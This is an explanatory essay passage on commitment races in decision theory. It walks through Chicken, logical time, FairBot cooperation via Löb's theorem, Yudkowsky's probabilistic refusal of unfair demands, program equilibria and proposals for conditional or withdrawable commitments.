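Kokotajlo adds that being "first" depends on when each agent learns of the other's commitment, not on when the commitment is made. At any point, an agent gives in to the commitments it has learned of by then. Suppose Bob throws out his steering wheel at 11:00, behind a hill, and Alice throws out hers at noon without having learned of it. They crash even though Bob committed an hour earlier. Now suppose Bob keeps his wheel and works out at 11:00 that Alice will throw hers out at noon. He resolves to swerve, and she wins because of a commitment she has not yet made.

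Some decision theorists call this other ordering *logical time*. Abram Demski discusses it in *Logical Time* (2018), which credits an earlier post by Scott Garrabrant with mentioning the idea. In Demski's example, a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, loses, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game never takes place, but her real move depends on it, so the real move is logically later. Someone who predicts an event is trying to be logically later than it, so two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later. In Chicken, however, a driver would do better to be earlier, so that the other driver has to adapt to her. Demski presents logical time as an informal aid to intuition and cautions against taking it too seriously.

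The idea of committing first is hardest to apply when two computer programs can read each other's code. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes four ways two decisions can be related. Neither party may know the other's decision, Alice may know Bob's, or Bob may know Alice's. In the fourth case, both parties delegate their decisions to such programs, so each decision can depend on the other.

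A program called FairBot shows how such a loop can work. It plays the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating if it can prove that the other program will cooperate and defecting otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate if they have enough time to search for a proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, making S true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both programs will find a proof that the other cooperates.

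The same reasoning can lead to a worse result. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes a program that cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, because "both defect" is now the statement that would be true if it were provable.

When two FairBot programs cooperate with each other, one may finish running an hour before the other, but that doesn't settle whose decision depended on whose. In *Saving Time* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2021), Garrabrant wants to say that each program's cooperation causes the other's, which would put each of them before the other. He hopes to avoid this loop by saying that an abstract proof of cooperation comes first and the two actual runs come after it. He admits that the standard theory of causal diagrams does not yet allow this, because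 in those diagrams the arrow runs from a detailed variable to its rough summary, and he needs the opposite.

### Refusing one time in six

Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argued that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to somebody who seems committed. Suppose he and another player can share $10, and the other player demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky thinks $5 would be fair, so he would accept the demand with probability slightly below 5/6. The other player can then expect slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6), so he would have done better to ask for the fair amount.

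The same method works for any larger demand. If the other player demands D dollars, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability just under 5/D.

| Demand | Probability of agreeing | Demander's average | Yudkowsky's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | just under 5/6 | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $8 | just under 5/8 | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $9 | just under 5/9 | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

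The calculation doesn't include when the other player made his commitment, so a demand for $6 earns him less than $5 whether he committed to it a minute ago or decades ago.

Kokotajlo agreed, and said this was why he had limited his claim to consequentialists. A consequentialist always accepts $4 if refusing would bring nothing. Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to do better, but he is not confident that the AI systems people build will be rational in this way, since an agent following standard theories of rational choice would take the $4.

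Two agents who both refuse unfair demands may also disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but one judges fairness by the *Nash bargaining solution* and the other by the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose there are 12 units to share, and Alice has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 6. Alice could have gained at most 6 and Bob at most 12, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 4 and Bob 8. If Alice insists on 6 and Bob on 8, their demands total 14 units, and each regards the other as the bully.

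Yudkowsky's method makes a disagreement about fairness less harmful than the all-out war that Kokotajlo fears. If Bob demands 8 and Alice thinks 6 is fair, she accepts slightly less than three times in four. They usually reach an agreement, but sometimes both get nothing. Even though both are trying to be fair, they do worse than if they had used the same standard.

A demander may also have committed himself without expecting anyone to respond as Yudkowsky does. Suppose that some people always give in to a demand for $6 and everyone else agrees 80 per cent of the time. If y is the proportion who always give in, demanding $6 brings

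y × $6 + (1 − y) × $4.80,

which is more than $5 if y is above one sixth. Someone who thinks that a quarter of people give in has good reason to commit to the demand, even though he will regret it when he meets somebody who refuses. People could deter him by agreeing less often. If they agreed only half the time, he would need to think that more than two thirds of people give in. But each time they met someone who had already committed himself, they would then average $2 instead of $3.20.

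The demander isn't acting foolishly given his beliefs, and Soto's argument that such beliefs may be poor applies to both sides. A commenter who had formulated versions of updateless decision theory wrote that he had thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 without making much progress. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory.

### Deciding before looking

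*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025 ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. If learning about the other side is what makes an agent give in, each side can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the other.

The two commitments may then conflict, so the post suggests a rule for keeping the damage small. For example, two parties each commit to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, and then a further half a per cent of the pie for every per cent its own share falls short of 51. Both end with 47 per cent. If both commit to taking D per cent, each ends with 200 − 3D per cent. They lose little if they demand slightly too much, but if both demand 60 per cent, each ends with only 20 per cent.

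Within days, the post's author found a flaw. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its commitment, and gives in to anyone who became immovable without foreseeing that the agent would give in. The exception saves the agent from fights it cannot win, and it encourages nobody to become immovable, because it doesn't apply to anyone who was counting on it. But if every agent reasons like this, those who blindly commit to large demands do best, and the race may start again.

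One reader answered that refusing an immovable opponent punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, even if the opponent can no longer decide anything. This is a good reason to refuse if the expected response of people like the refuser influenced that decision. It fails only for opponents who did not foresee the response. The post's author suggested that a simple mind might still imagine part of a more complex mind's reasoning and be influenced by it. This is possible, but much less secure than the original claim that an agent only has to avoid looking.

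### Commitments that depend on commitments

Another way to make order irrelevant is to let each side's commitment depend on the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation in this game. Bob defects whichever commitment Alice makes, because defecting gets him 3 instead of 2 if she commits to cooperate and 1 instead of 0 if she commits to defect.

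Kalai and colleagues proposed *conditional commitments* in 2010. Di Giovanni and Clifton explain the idea in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), using a program that Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004. The program compares the other player's source code with its own, cooperates if the two match, and otherwise defects. If Alice submits this program, Bob's choices compare as follows:

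| Bob submits | Alice's program | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| A program that always defects | defects | 1, 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | defects | 3, 0 |

Bob does best to submit the same program, and if he does, Alice cannot do better with a different one. Game theorists call this a *program equilibrium*. Neither player has to commit first, because they submit their programs at the same time and each program responds to the other when it runs.

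The result holds only if each program can read the other's actual code and the players are sure that the code they submit is the code that will run. Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that such transparency was beyond existing systems, and they treated the results as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate.

Reading a commitment also doesn't reveal everything that matters. In an example that Di Giovanni and Clifton adapt from research on war, two countries dispute a territory, and one is stronger than the other believes. It could prove this by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, so it keeps them out. The other country then offers too little, and they fight. Di Giovanni and Clifton propose commitments that also govern disclosure. The underestimated country would admit the inspectors only if the other side's commitment ruled out exploiting the weak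 point.

The commitments must also be compatible. If Bob's program does the same thing as Alice's but contains an extra space, the two texts do not match and both programs defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) discusses a less fragile program devised by Caspar Oesterheld. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. If the other program also simulates, the simulations form a chain that continues until one program cooperates outright. With ε at 5 per cent, the chain is 20 runs long on average. An opponent that always defects gets 1 + 2ε, or 1.10, which is much less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

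This program can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of itself. The problem returns with programs built on different principles. The podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (AXRP, 2026) discusses whether programs that search for proofs are compatible with programs that simulate.

A more serious problem is that players can want different equilibria. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a player might write a program that defects unless the other player accepts an outcome barely better for them than mutual defection. Suppose Alice's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time if Bob's always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. If Bob complies, Alice averages 2.4 and he averages 1.2. He would get at most 1 by refusing, so he complies if he reads her program before writing his own. If she reads his first and it is Tennenholtz's program,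 she does best to copy it, and each gets 2. If neither sees the other's program before writing, and she submits her 60 per cent program while he submits Tennenholtz's, both programs defect.

With conditional commitments, it therefore doesn't matter which program runs first, but it can still matter which player learns of the other's program before choosing their own. Another reply under the post similarly argued that a conditional commitment is still a commitment, and somebody has to think of the right conditions. While doing so, an agent might realise that some opponents will threaten it whatever it does, and weaken its conditions to accommodate them.

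One suggestion is to commit early only to a method. Two agents could each resolve that, when they meet, they will use what they know by then to agree on a picture of the world, and apply some accepted standard of fairness to it. They would not need to guess the facts in advance. But if one has committed to the Nash bargaining solution and the other to Kalai–Smorodinsky, they will disagree about the division even when they agree on every fact.

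### Commitments that can be withdrawn

Some of these collisions happen only because one party commits before learning that the other already has. One proposal would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, so that everyone has time to find out. A shared system records when each party commits. Before the period ends, each party submits a sealed final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and the party that committed later may make its decision depend on the earlier party's.

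Suppose the period is one minute. Alice throws out her wheel one second after the start, and Bob, who hasn't seen her do it, throws out his a second later. They can get their wheels back when the minute is up. Bob learns from the record that Alice was first, so he submits a sealed decision to withdraw his commitment if she keeps hers. Alice decides to keep hers. When the system opens the decisions, Bob gets his wheel back and swerves.

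The decisions have to be sealed because otherwise a driver could win a new race by proving early that she would not withdraw. For the same reason, anybody who learns a sealed decision early can cancel the commitment. A driver might still get around these rules by announcing her decision and paying a trusted agent to seal it for her without telling her how.

One critic objected that the delay changes nothing, because the second driver could always have chosen not to commit and the payoffs are the same. The critic added that a driver who would lose her lead under the system would use an irrevocable commitment instead. A defender replied that the second driver committed himself only because he hadn't heard about the first driver's commitment. Once he hears about it, his own is pointless and he is glad to withdraw it. The first driver keeps her lead because her decision becomes final before his.

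The defender is right about accidental collisions, but by making the race safer, the delay gives every driver a reason to join it. If both drivers throw out their wheels immediately and each is equally likely to be recorded first, each averages 0 instead of losing 10. Throwing immediately is therefore better than looking first, whatever the other driver does. It brings 1 instead of 0 against a driver who looks, and 0 instead of −1 against one who throws. Without the delay, throwing immediately was better only for a driver who was more than 90 per cent sure that the other would look.

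That may be a good tradeoff, since nobody has to crash. The proposal's stated aim is a single race at the beginning and calm afterwards, and in complicated disputes the parties could use the period to notice conflicts and negotiate. But it works only if binding oneself outside the system is harder than doing so within it, and its author considers this the hardest part to arrange.

### The order of learning

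In this system, the date on which a party commits really does decide who gives way, because the rules say so. In the other races, the date matters only through what somebody has learned. One reader of Kokotajlo's post observed that a driver can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to throw out a wheel. (The reply was that putting on a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, to act on what one already believes, and can end in a crash.)

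Committing early can also make a commitment worse, because an agent who has thought less is more likely to choose badly. The order of learning matters here too, but the learning is the agent's own. "Too early" in this sense means before thinking the matter through, whatever the agent's age, so someone who binds herself at sixty without thinking has committed too early. Commitment races are dangerous because an agent's aim of committing before the other side has settled what it will do conflicts with its aim of first working out what would be wise.

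A comment on *Logical Time* puts more weight on the act of adopting a commitment. In its version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver has already noticed that the hitchhiker is lying, and the hitchhiker wants a second chance. Repeating her promise won't help, because he has no reason to think she has changed since she lied. She has to convince him that she has since learned something and become a person who will pay. He only needs to know whether she is now such a person, but he has no reason to read her face again unless he believes she has changed since he first read it.
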